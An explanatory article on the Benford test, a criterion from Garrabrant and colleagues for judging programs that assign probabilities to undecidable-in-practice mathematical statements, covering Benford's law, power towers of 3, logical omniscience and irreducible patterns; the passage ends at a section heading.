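# The Benford test: predicting the leading digits of numbers too large to compute

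## Probabilities for calculations nobody can finish

The Benford test is a criterion for judging computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed it in 2014 and published it with five co-authors in 2015. The test uses a family of whole numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3, that soon become far too large for any computer to write out. Arithmetic determines whether each number begins with the digit 1, but a program may not have time to do the calculation. Garrabrant proposed that such a program should give the statement "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" a probability that approaches log₁₀(2), about 0.301, as n grows. This figure comes from Benford's law, a rule about how often each digit appears at the front of a number.

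The small n is the number of arrows. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on.

Researchers use the term logical uncertainty for uncertainty about statements that known axioms settle but that one lacks the time to work out. Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is different because it comes from missing facts. Anyone who knows arithmetic could find the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 given enough time and paper.

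### Probability without chance

A probability is hard to interpret when the statement it describes is already true or false. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to reach it, and most people who think about it give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. But the definition of π fixes the digit, so nothing about it is random. When Yuan wrote, mathematicians had not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π in the long run. People make similar guesses about primes. Before trying any divisions, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number around 10¹⁰⁰.

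Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, use the word "probability" in the same way. Their probabilities measure how unsure one might reasonably be about a sentence whose truth value nobody has calculated, and involve no random variables. These probabilities can still be good or bad. If someone gives probability 0.1 to each of a thousand statements of the form "this far-off digit of π is a 7", and about a hundred turn out true, the guesses were well judged. Someone who said 0.3 each time and bet at those odds would have steadily lost money.

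*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the conference version of the 2015 preprint, names planning and automatic programming as areas where a good guess about a program's result, made before running it, could guide a search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, supported much of the work on the Benford test. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a reasoner that can know a programming language and a program written in it without knowing what the program outputs. They judged that there was still no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

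### Logical omniscience

The ordinary rules of probability do not allow any of these guesses. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B holds whenever A does. Let B be any theorem, and let A be the finitely many axioms used in its proof, joined by "and". Anyone certain of the axioms gives A probability 1, so they must also give B probability 1, however long the proof is and whether or not anybody has found it. By the same reasoning, they must give probability 0 to anything the axioms refute.

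Anyone who obeys the rules of probability is already certain of every consequence of their beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite Rohit Parikh's 1987 paper on the problem as an early statement of it. For example, a finite calculation yields the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, and that calculation, written out step by step, is a proof. So one of the ten possible sentences about that digit must have probability 1, and the other nine must have probability 0. Giving each sentence a probability of 1/10 breaks the rules, and the only way to obey them is to finish the calculation.

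*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) takes a historical example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French scholar, believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. A 1903 proof showed that it is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, Mersenne's belief implied that 0 = 1. Nobody would call him irrational for this, but the probability axioms cannot describe his state of mind.

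They also have no way to describe how such a mistake gets corrected. The standard way to learn from evidence is to condition on it. After learning B, one replaces the probability of A with the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. If B is a theorem, its probability is already 1 and "A and B" is as probable as A, so conditioning on B changes nothing. But as Yuan points out, mathematicians do change their minds merely because they have thought longer and proved something new.

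Dropping the rules would leave no standard for telling a sensible guess from a silly one, so several researchers tried to keep them in a smaller space. Gaifman's proposal, as Demski reports it, gives probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop, describes a mathematician of this kind, whose finite memory holds a fixed stock of sentences. If a proof has to use sentences outside the stock, its conclusion can keep an intermediate probability. The mathematician is still omniscient, but only about the sentences in the stock. Garrabrant, opening the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* in which he first set out his own approach, explained that many proposals keep some omniscience because it makes a system predictable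 enough for people to prove theorems about it. He wanted theorems too, and got them by letting a program run forever and asking whether its probabilities eventually become good.

### Numbered sentences, proof search and time

The approach starts with a list of questions. The axioms are those of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which almost all ordinary mathematics can rest. Sentences in the formal language of ZFC are finite strings of symbols, so we can list them all, for instance from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Garrabrant and colleagues write the list as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Question N is "How probable is φ_N?" A predictor is a program that takes N and returns a probability.

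A program that Garrabrant and colleagues call L settles the questions by searching for proofs. A program can mechanically check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof, so L goes through all strings in order of length and stops at the first one that proves φ_N or its negation. If it finds a proof of φ_N, it accepts N, and φ_N is provable. If it finds a proof of the negation, it rejects N, and φ_N is disprovable. Some sentences are undecidable, which means that ZFC proves neither them nor their negations, and L runs forever on those. While L is still running, no program can tell in general which of the three cases applies.

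The last piece is a time bound, T(N), the number of steps that a program may use on question number N. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any increasing function that is at least N and at most 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k, so programs get more time on later questions. That upper limit is 3 to the power N when k = 1 and a tower of N threes when k = 2. But k stays the same for every question, while the numbers in the Benford test gain an arrow at each step, so they eventually outgrow any allowed bound.

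Within its time limit, a predictor can run L on easier questions, record which ones L accepts and which it rejects, and use those results to guess the answers to harder ones.

### Harder questions for a longer time

Time also makes it hard to judge a predictor. A program could answer ½ to everything, run L in the background, and change its answer to 1 or 0 when L stops. L stops after finitely many steps on any provable or disprovable sentence, and from then on the program's answer is exactly right. Garrabrant noted on the forum that any machine that searches through all proofs does this. A program with no skill at guessing can therefore pass a test that only checks whether its answers are eventually right.

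In much of the earlier work, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it in the preprint, a program outputs an endless sequence of numbers for each sentence, and the limit of the sequence is the sentence's probability. No program can compute such limits in general. Assigning 1 to provable sentences and 0 to disprovable ones is easy, and all the difficulty is in choosing sensible values for the undecidable ones. Gaifman's 1964 work on probabilities in first-order logic did not require the probabilities to be computable, even in the limit.

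Demski's 2012 proposal builds a theory by picking sentences at random, favoring short ones, and discarding any that contradict those already chosen. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A provable sentence never contradicts anything consistent, so it is eventually picked and its probability is 1. Since nobody can check for consistency in finite time, Demski gives an approximation that searches longer and longer for contradictions and approaches the true value. Until the search is long enough to find a sentence's proof, the sentence is handled like an unprovable one and is weighed by how well it fits the evidence. Demski did not present this as a full solution to logical omniscience.

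Hahn's workshop note gives a reason for doubt, which he credits to Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences are true. The natural probability for each is 0.9. Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each sentence it meets until it has declared 10% of the collection false. That takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ flips, after which it must declare the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ sentences true. On average the result is right, since a fifth of the sentences at 0.5 and four fifths at 1 make 0.9. But the process meets short sentences first, so any sentence with a short description almost certainly falls among the coin flips and gets about 0.5, although only its brevity distinguishes it from the rest.

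Christiano himself made some progress towards a method that runs in finite time. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes an algorithm of his that he calls tractable. According to the abstract, the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency in a way that suits bounded reasoners while keeping useful inferences.

Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about limits with a simpler example. Suppose someone wants a quick probability for a question from a class in which 25% have turned out true. A sensible answer is about 0.25. A predictor that says 0.5 until it finds a proof converges to the same final answers as one that says 0.25, so a standard that considers only the limit doesn't distinguish them. But if each guess is scored by its squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, the predictor at 0.5 averages 0.25 per question while the questions are still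 open, and the predictor at 0.25 averages 0.1875.

Garrabrant's remedy was to make the questions harder as the time allowed grows. The predictor answers question N within its time limit, then moves on to N + 1. One then looks at its answers along an infinite sequence of questions of the same kind. For π, these would be statements about digits further and further out, always too far to compute in the time available, and the answers should converge to 1/10. Waiting for L no longer helps, because the predictor must answer each question long before L could settle it. The limit is now taken over many sentences within a single assignment of probabilities, whereas Demski's is taken over many assignments for a single sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call this asymptotic logical uncertainty.

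A reader of the forum post asked whether the scheme gives probabilities only to an infinite sequence and not to its individual members. It does give one to each member, since the predictor must answer every question. But the scheme provides no basis for calling any particular answer wrong, because a predictor could return nonsense for its first trillion questions and still converge. The guarantee is limited to convergence so that it can be proved.

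The standard also covers only part of good mathematical guessing. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates reasoning about logical relationships (if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A) from reasoning about frequencies (90% of similar claims have been true, so the starting point for this one is 90%). The Benford test is about frequencies. To build it, Garrabrant needed a sequence of very hard questions with a frequency that everyone could agree on.

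### Benford's law and the powers of 3

Under Benford's law, the leading decimal digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). This frequency falls as d increases, from 30.1% for 1 to 4.6% for 9. The nine frequencies add up to 100% because the factors 2/1, 3/2, 4/3, ..., 10/9 multiply to 10, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.

Hill (1996), in *A Statistical Derivation of the Significant-Digit Law*, traces the law to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the first pages of logarithm tables wore out faster than the last. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the rule and supported it with more than twenty thousand entries from twenty tables, including the surface areas of 335 rivers and the specific heats of 1,389 compounds. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman later gave convincing evidence that Benford had adjusted his rounding to improve the fit, though Hill considers the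 unadjusted data a remarkably good match too.

Many lists don't follow Benford's law. Telephone numbers in one region tend to begin with the same few digits. Even among the counting numbers, the share that start with 1 never settles. It is one ninth up to 999 and about five ninths up to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between those values as the range grows. Relying on the law for a particular sequence therefore requires a proof, which exists for the powers of 3.

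The first step of the proof is to write 3ᵏ as 10 to the power k·log₁₀(3) and split the exponent into its whole part and its fractional part f. The whole part only shifts the decimal point, so the digits of 3ᵏ are those of 10ᶠ, which is at least 1 and less than 10. The first digit of 3ᵏ is therefore d exactly when f lies between log₁₀(d) and log₁₀(d + 1). The length of that interval is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is Benford's frequency for d. For d = 1, the interval runs from 0 to 0.301. The remaining step is to show that the fractional parts are spread evenly, so that the share falling in each interval equals its length.

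The fractional parts of the exponents k·log₁₀(3) spread evenly because log₁₀(3), about 0.4771, is irrational. If it were a fraction a/b, 10ᵃ would equal 3ᵇ, which is impossible because 10ᵃ is even and 3ᵇ is odd. If the fractional parts are drawn as points on a circle of circumference 1, going from 3ᵏ to 3ᵏ⁺² adds 0.9542 to the exponent, which moves the point back by 0.0458. The points for every second power therefore take about 22 steps to go round the circle, and on each lap 6 or 7 of them land between 0 and 0.301, where the leading digit is 1.

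Moving 44 powers of 3 ahead shifts the fractional part of the logarithm by only 0.0067, and moving 153 ahead shifts it by less than 0.0005. Even smaller steps always exist because log₁₀(3) is irrational, so no two powers have the same fractional part, and infinitely many different points on a finite circle must include pairs that are arbitrarily close together. With a step of size δ, the share of points that fall in any interval matches the interval's length to within about δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the long-run share equals the length exactly. Miller and Takloo-Bighash (2006), in *Applications of Probability*, prove the general result for every sequence that multiplies by a fixed number r at each step, provided log₁₀(r) is irrational. The condition is needed because the powers of 10, for example, all begin with a 1.

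The first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, already come close:

| Leading digit | Benford frequency | Expected among 20 | Found in 3¹ to 3²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 1.3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9 | 1 |

The six that begin with a 1 are 3⁹, 3¹¹, 3¹³, 3¹⁵, 3¹⁷ and 3¹⁹. The fractional parts of their logarithms follow the backward walk, falling from 0.294 to 0.248, 0.203, 0.157, 0.111 and 0.065. A pattern this regular allows a much better prediction for an ordinary power of 3 than the law's probability of 0.301. Even if the exponent k has a hundred digits, a computer can multiply it by log₁₀(3), taken to a little over a hundred decimal places, and immediately find the leading digit from the fractional part of the product.

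The shortcut fails for 3↑ⁿ3 once there are three or more arrows. Each of these numbers is a power of 3, but the exponent is itself a tower of at least trillions of threes. Finding the fractional part of the number's base-10 logarithm would require log₁₀(3) to about as many decimal places as the exponent has digits. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. They argue that the only reasonable quick answer is to treat it as just another power of 3 and assign a probability of 0.301 to its first digit being 1.

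### From 2014 to 2016

Garrabrant describes the origin of the proposal in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He and Demski had been working on probabilities for undecidable sentences, and had already given up on one scheme, when they visited MIRI in August 2014. The discussion there turned to the probability that a sufficiently late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards, he posed a new problem to the study group they ran in Los Angeles. He wanted an algorithm that would find the right probability for any sequence of sentences whose truth values look random to every sufficiently fast algorithm. The leading digits of huge numbers made the problem concrete and gave the test its name.

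For six months the group found no algorithm that passed the test. In March 2015 Garrabrant had one that did, which he calls "really hacky and ugly". He began publishing the work in forum posts that May, including one on the Benford test on 31 May, and the preprint followed in October. The conference paper, with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen added as an author, appeared in the proceedings of AGI 2016, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in New York from 16 to 19 July. It leaves out several proofs for lack of space and cites the preprint for them.

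## The Benford test

Three rules define the numbers in the Benford test. With one arrow, 3↑k is 3ᵏ. With any number of arrows, 3↑ⁿ1 is 3. In all other cases, 3↑ⁿk equals 3↑ⁿ⁻¹m, where m is 3↑ⁿ(k − 1). The last rule removes an arrow and puts a larger number on the right. Applying it enough times leaves a single arrow, which gives an ordinary power of 3.

The rules give the three numbers introduced earlier, with 3↑3 equal to 27, 3↑↑3 equal to 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 equal to a tower of that many threes. In the sequence 3↑↑↑1, 3↑↑↑2, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, each number after the first is a tower of threes whose height is the previous number. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is the entry at position 3↑↑↑3 in this sequence.

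The first two Benford sentences are false, because 27 begins with a 2 and 7,625,597,484,987 begins with a 7. Nobody knows whether the third is true.

### Why the first digits are out of reach

The first digit of 3 to the power M depends on the fractional part of M·log₁₀(3). Multiplying by M also multiplies any error in log₁₀(3) by M, so the logarithm must be accurate to about one or two more decimal places than M has digits.

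For a tower of four threes, M is 7,625,597,484,987, which has 13 digits. Multiplying M by the base-10 logarithm of 3, taken to fifteen places as 0.477121254719662, gives about 3,638,334,640,024.10. The fractional part is about 0.10, so the tower begins with a 1, and the whole part gives its length, 3,638,334,640,025 digits. This tower is the exponent of the next one.

| Threes in the tower | Number of digits | First digit |
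|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 3,638,334,640,025 | 1 |
| 5 | about 6 followed by 3,638,334,640,023 zeros | unknown |

Computing the first digit in any row requires log₁₀(3) to about as many decimal places as the row above has digits. For five threes, that is more than 3.6 trillion places. Ripà (2026), in *Initial digit of the decimal expansion of the tetration 3^^n*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the first digits for up to four threes and describes the fifth as currently out of computational reach. In a 2021 Mathematics Stack Exchange thread, *how do i calculate the first n digits and last m digits*, a commenter thought five threes might be feasible "with extreme computational power", but with one more "the game is over". Six threes would require more decimal places than there are atoms in the observable universe, and 3↑↑↑3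 is a tower of trillions of threes.

The same difficulty can be seen in base 3, because the exponent of each tower is itself a power of 3. Multiplying a number by 3 moves its base-3 digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by 10 moves its decimal digits. The exponent of the five-threes tower is 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987, so multiplying log₁₀(3) by it moves the first 7,625,597,484,987 base-3 digits after the point to the left of the point. The remaining digits form the fractional part, which determines the first decimal digit of the tower. Every Benford sentence is a statement of this kind about the base-3 digits of log₁₀(3) from some place onwards. From the third sentence on, those places are so far out that the sentences resemble guesses about remote digits of π.

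The last digit of every number in the test is easy to find, even for 3↑↑↑↑3. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1. In each number in the test, the exponent of 3 is itself an odd power of 3, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the number ends in 7. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the first digit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say only that it is "probably very difficult" to compute.

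### The definition

Garrabrant and colleagues state the test for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Let M(N) be the probability that the machine M gives in answer to question N. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the positions of the Benford sentences in the list of all sentences, so that question s₅ is whether 3↑⁵3 begins with a 1. The machine passes the Benford test if M(sₙ) converges to log₁₀(2) as n grows. On question N it may use at most a fixed multiple of R(N) steps, where

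R(N) = T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N).

The predictor's running time is usually written as O(R(N)). It gets more time than T(N) so that it can try many other programs on the same question, running each for up to T(N) steps. With the smallest bound, T(N) = N, and base-2 logarithms, the predictor gets about 10¹⁶ steps for question 1,000.

To converge, the answers must eventually come within any given distance of log₁₀(2) and stay there, which is stricter than being right on average. Suppose a machine outputs ½ whenever n is a power of 10 and log₁₀(2) the rest of the time. Its average error tends to zero because powers of 10 become increasingly rare, but it still fails because it outputs ½ infinitely often.

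### The first version

Garrabrant's forum post of 31 May 2015 uses a different sequence, n↑ⁿn, which begins 1, 4, 3↑↑↑3, 4↑↑↑↑4. If n is a power of 10, then n↑ⁿn is also a power of 10 and begins with a 1, so a good predictor should give probability 1 to sentences 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For every other n, the post gives the target probability as 1/log 10, where the logarithm is to base 2. This equals log₁₀(2).

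The machines in this first version guessed 0 or 1 for each sentence instead of stating a probability. They had 2ⁿ steps to print their first n guesses and could toss coins to decide. To express the idea that no machine could do better than chance, Garrabrant compared them with a guesser that says "true" with probability 1 when n is a power of 10 and 0.301 otherwise. He assumed that no machine's chance of getting the first n Benford sentences all right exceeds this guesser's by more than a constant factor. For example, if six of twenty sentences are true and none of the twenty is a power-of-10 case, the guesser gets them all right with probability 0.301⁶ × 0.699¹⁴, or about 5 in a million, compared with about 1 in a million for someone who tosses a fair coin.

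In a later post, Garrabrant replaced n↑ⁿn with 3↑ⁿ3. No power of 3 greater than 1 is a power of 10, so the reasonable answer is now the same for every sentence and the definitions have fewer messy cases. He noted that the change does not weaken the test, and that the program he then presented would also pass the old version. He also switched to deterministic machines that output the probability itself.

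### The argument for 0.301

Every number in the test is a power of 3. The argument for 0.301 rests on the assumption that the first digits of these particular powers follow Benford's law. If so, 30.1% of the Benford sentences are true in the long run.

But a predictor that always gives 0.301 can match this frequency and still do badly. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (Cai, Hildebrand and Li, 2018) lists the leading digits of the first fifty powers of 2. Fifteen are 1s, as Benford's law predicts, but the digits are the block 2481361251 four times, followed by 2481371251. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, which barely changes its leading digits, so copying the digit ten places earlier correctly predicts 39 of the 40 digits from the eleventh on.

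The sequence n↑ⁿn has a subtler problem. Some of its terms are powers of 10, which are too rare to affect the overall frequency, but anyone who notices them knows that their first digit is 1. So the argument also has to assume that no fast rule gives a better probability on any part of the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the truth values then look like flips of a coin that comes up "true" with probability log₁₀(2).

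If the truth values of the sentences look like flips of a biased coin, a predictor should assign each sentence a probability equal to the coin's bias. Suppose the predictor is scored by squared error and assigns probability q to a sentence that is true with probability p. The error is (1 − q)² if the sentence is true and q² if it is false, so the expected error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on q, so the expected error is smallest when q = p.

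With p = 0.301, always predicting 0.301 gives an expected squared error of 0.210. Predicting 1/9, as if the nine possible first digits were equally likely, gives 0.246, barely better than the 0.250 from always predicting ½. Always predicting 0, because most of the sentences are false, gives 0.301.

### Do the towers follow Benford's law?

Nobody has proved that the leading digits of power towers of 3 follow Benford's law. The proof for ordinary powers of 3 uses every exponent 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the towers skip nearly all of them. A sequence of powers of 3 can grow arbitrarily fast and still break the law, because infinitely many powers of 3 begin with a 1 and the sequence can consist only of those.

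The nearest general result is a theorem that Hermann Weyl proved in 1916. If a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on are different whole numbers, then for almost every number θ, the fractional parts of a(1)θ, a(2)θ, a(3)θ and so on spread evenly between 0 and 1. "Almost every" means that a θ chosen at random from an interval has this property with probability 1. Here a(n) is the exponent in 3↑ⁿ3 and θ is log₁₀(3). The theorem allows exceptions, so it doesn't prove that log₁₀(3) has the property.

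There can be many exceptions. *Exceptional Points for Density Modulo 1* (2024) cites a theorem of Erdős and Taylor about sequences of whole numbers in which each term is at least some fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the term before. For any such sequence, the exceptional θ form a set of Hausdorff dimension 1. Hausdorff dimension can distinguish the sizes of sets whose total length is zero. A single point has dimension 0 and the whole line has dimension 1, so by this measure the set of exceptions is as large as possible.

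For the tower exponents, one can construct an exception very close to log₁₀(3). The construction starts with a tiny interval around log₁₀(3). As θ moves across it, the product a(3)·θ moves through a huge range, because a(3) is a tower of trillions of threes. The interval must therefore contain a smaller one where the fractional part of the product stays below 0.301. The same step works inside that smaller interval with a(4), which is so much larger than a(3) that the product again moves through a huge range. Repeating it with a(5) and so on gives intervals that shrink to a single θ. If c is 10 to the power θ, then c raised to the power a(n) begins with a 1 for every n from 3 onwards. The starting interval can be so small that c agrees with 3 to more decimal places than anyone could ever write down.

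So for the base c, nearly all the sentences are true, and 0.301 would be a bad answer. A proof that the towers of threes follow Benford's law would have to use some exact property of 3 that c lacks.

Published results on fast-growing sequences cover only sequences that grow far more slowly than the towers. *Fast growing sequences of numbers and the first digit phenomenon* (Massé and Schneider, 2015) proves Benford's law for the superfactorials (1!·2!·…·n!) and the hyperfactorials (1¹·2²·…·nⁿ). Both grow quickly, but the tenth superfactorial has only 28 digits.

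The sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the last, grows much faster, though still far more slowly than the towers. Its terms are 2 to the power 2ⁿ. According to Cai and colleagues, mathematicians in 2018 expected it to follow Benford's law but had no proof. The difficulty comes from a link with the binary digits of log₁₀(2). Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, so the fractional part of 2ⁿ·log₁₀(2) is below ½ exactly when the binary digit of log₁₀(2) at place n + 1 is 0. A proof that these fractional parts spread evenly would therefore also prove that half of the binary digits of log₁₀(2) are 0s. Such questions about a specific constant are notoriously hard, and mathematicians have struggled with the corresponding one for π.

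Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, describe the same situation for sequences that repeatedly apply a formula such as x² + 1. With a randomly chosen starting number, the sequence follows Benford's law with probability 1, but infinitely many starting numbers give sequences that do not. For example, repeatedly squaring 10 produces only powers of 10, which all begin with 1. For the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, where each number is the square of the last plus 1, they knew of "no theory at all" that could decide whether it follows the law. Cai and colleagues conclude more generally that theorems about almost all sequences show that well-behaved ones exist but cannot determine whether a given sequence is one of them.

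The evidence for the towers is therefore indirect. Only two first digits are known, neither of them a 1, and two cases are almost no evidence about a long-run frequency. The main support is that exceptions have probability zero in Weyl's theorem and nobody has found a reason why log₁₀(3) should be an exception. This is a respectable basis for a conjecture in mathematics, and people use the same reasoning when they give each digit of π a probability of one tenth.

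In a footnote to the conference paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call it a conjecture that seems likely that 3↑ⁿ3 follows Benford's law. They add that the conjecture is "not too important" because any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows the law could replace 3↑ⁿ3. Garrabrant had told a doubtful reader on the forum that he believed the assumption himself, but that anyone who didn't could substitute another sequence they considered pseudorandom, meaning that no fast program can distinguish it from a random sequence, although it is deterministic.

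The reply is good as far as the choice of sequence goes, but a replacement with a proof is not easy to find. Benford's law has been proved for the powers of 3, the factorials and the superfactorials, but these are too easy for the test because a computer can quickly find their first digits by adding up logarithms. For sequences that seem hard enough, such as the towers, the law is a conjecture, so anyone using the test has to accept an unproved claim about a hard sequence.

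### Patterns and computing power

The assumption that no fast rule does better is stronger than Benford's law, because it also rules out any fast way of picking out a subset of the towers in which, say, half begin with a 1. Proving it would require showing something about every possible program that runs within the time limit.

There are informal reasons to believe it. In the sequence of repeated squares, each first digit gives some information about the next. A number that begins with a 1 lies between 1 and 2 times a power of 10, so its square lies between 1 and 4 times a power of 10 and must begin with 1, 2 or 3. The first digits of the towers don't help in this way. Going from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 also means raising a number to a power, but the power is so large that one would need an astronomical number of leading digits of 3↑↑↑3 to learn anything about the first digit of 3↑↑↑↑3. Knowing the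 first million would not help a program guess it.

A reader of the May 2015 post doubted that the Benford test was a sensible requirement at every level of computing power, noting that n↑ⁿn is even whenever n is even. Garrabrant replied that parity matters little because it depends on the last digit, while the test concerns the first.

That answers the example, but the wider doubt is partly justified. The definition allows many time bounds, from T(N) = N up to 3↑ᵏN for any fixed k, and the target is log₁₀(2) for all of them. A longer time limit allows more programs that might find a pattern, so the assumption becomes stronger as T grows. Suppose a rule predicted many of the first digits but took 3↑↑N steps (a tower of N threes) to run. A predictor with T(N) = N could not use the rule and should still assign probability 0.301. If the predictor had enough time to run it, 0.301 would be the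 wrong probability for the sentences the rule predicts. The test is a sound requirement for a given T only if no program that runs within T can find a pattern in the towers' first digits, and nobody has proved this for any T in the range.

### Passing by hard-coding

A program can pass the Benford test by ignoring the question and answering log₁₀(2) every time. The test requires this probability for the Benford sentences, but the program also gives it to "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". The program can't always answer 0.30103, because its answers must converge to log₁₀(2), and 0.30103 is about four billionths too high. It can instead calculate log₁₀(2) to N decimal places on question N, which takes far less time than the limit allows.

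A programmer who knows in advance which sequence the judges will use can hard-code the answer. Changing the sequence does not help, because the programmer can change the hard-coded number too. Requiring sensible answers to other questions does not help either, because a program can check whether a question has the form "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", answer log₁₀(2) if it does, and use any other method for the rest.

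Right after defining the test, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it is easy to pass "by hard-coding in the probability" and harder to pass "in a natural way". They do not define "natural", and it is hard to see how they could for a single sequence. Passing depends only on a program's answers and running time, and a program that has learned the frequency may give the same answers as one whose author typed it in. Their solution is the generalized Benford test, which requires a predictor to converge to the right probability on every sequence that looks like flips of a biased coin, whatever the bias.

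The original test is still useful as an example of what a good predictor should be able to do. A reader can work out by hand why 0.301 is reasonable, and any general method that gave a different answer would have something wrong with it. Passing the test proves little, however, unless we also know how the method reached its answer.

### The weak Benford test

Garrabrant also defined an easier version, the weak Benford test, in the May 2015 post. In this version, the predictor may use the fact that it will be judged only on the Benford sentences. He describes the full test as predicting L, the program that settles questions by searching for proofs, on all sentences, and the weak test as predicting a modified L that gives the usual result on the Benford sentences and 0 on everything else. He calls the distinction informal because the programs receive the same questions in both versions and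 have to converge to the same number.

The weak version is easier because the Benford sentences are already separated from the others. A predictor could keep a record of the Benford sentences that L has settled so far and answer with the share that were true. If the towers follow Benford's law, this share converges to 0.301, so the program doesn't need to contain that number in advance.

With T(N) = N, the predictor would converge very slowly. It cannot settle the third Benford sentence until N is comparable to a tower of trillions of threes. Until then, its record contains only 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and its estimate is 0. The test allows this because N eventually becomes large enough for the predictor to add another result to its record.

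The same method fails in the full test. The list of all sentences includes simple sums, statements about primes, theorems of geometry and endless variations on each, and L settles them in no helpful order. The share of all settled sentences that turned out true has no particular connection with first digits. To answer 0.301 on a Benford sentence, a predictor has to recognise, without being told, that the earlier sentences about towers are the relevant ones. It could instead group the sentence with all statements about powers of 3, or all statements that contain the digit 1, and each group could have a different frequency of true sentences.

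## Irreducible patterns and the general form of the test

The generalized Benford test needs an exact definition of a sequence whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. Arithmetic fixes every truth value, so the definition can concern only what programs can detect within the time bound T(N).

Garrabrant and colleagues define an irreducible pattern with probability p as an infinite sequence of sentences, each provable or disprovable, that meets two conditions. First, some program can tell within the time limit whether a given sentence belongs to the sequence. Second, if any fast program selects sentences from the sequence by accepting some question numbers and rejecting others, the fraction of selected sentences that are provable must be close to p.

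In symbols, let S be the set of question numbers in the sequence, and let W be a selection program that is k(W) bits long. On question N, W has T(N) steps in which to accept. List the members of S that W accepts in increasing order, and let r(m, W) be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that

|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

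for every program W and every m from 3 upwards, as long as W accepts at least m members of S. The logarithms are natural, and m starts at 3 because log log m is negative when m is 2. The constant c may differ from one sequence to another, but within a sequence the same c has to work for all programs and all m.

For the Benford sentences, W might accept every sentence, only those with even n, or only those with prime n. In each case, the share of accepted sentences whose number begins with a 1 must converge to 0.301.

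### Recognising the sequence quickly

The definition requires that a fast program can recognise the sequence. Without this requirement, the true Benford sentences, if there are infinitely many, would form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, because all of them are provable and every selection program would give a frequency of 1. A predictor would then have to converge to 1 on these sentences and to 0.301 on all Benford sentences, including these, which is impossible. The requirement rules out this sequence if, as is generally assumed, no fast program can identify the true Benford sentences.

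This requirement prevents two patterns from conflicting in this way. Suppose that S₁ has probability p₁, S₂ has probability p₂, and they share infinitely many sentences. The program that recognises S₂ runs within the time limit, so it also counts as a selection program for S₁. It selects the shared sentences from S₁, so the frequency among them must approach p₁. Swapping the roles of S₁ and S₂ shows that the same frequency must approach p₂, so p₁ = p₂.

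### Longer programs get more slack

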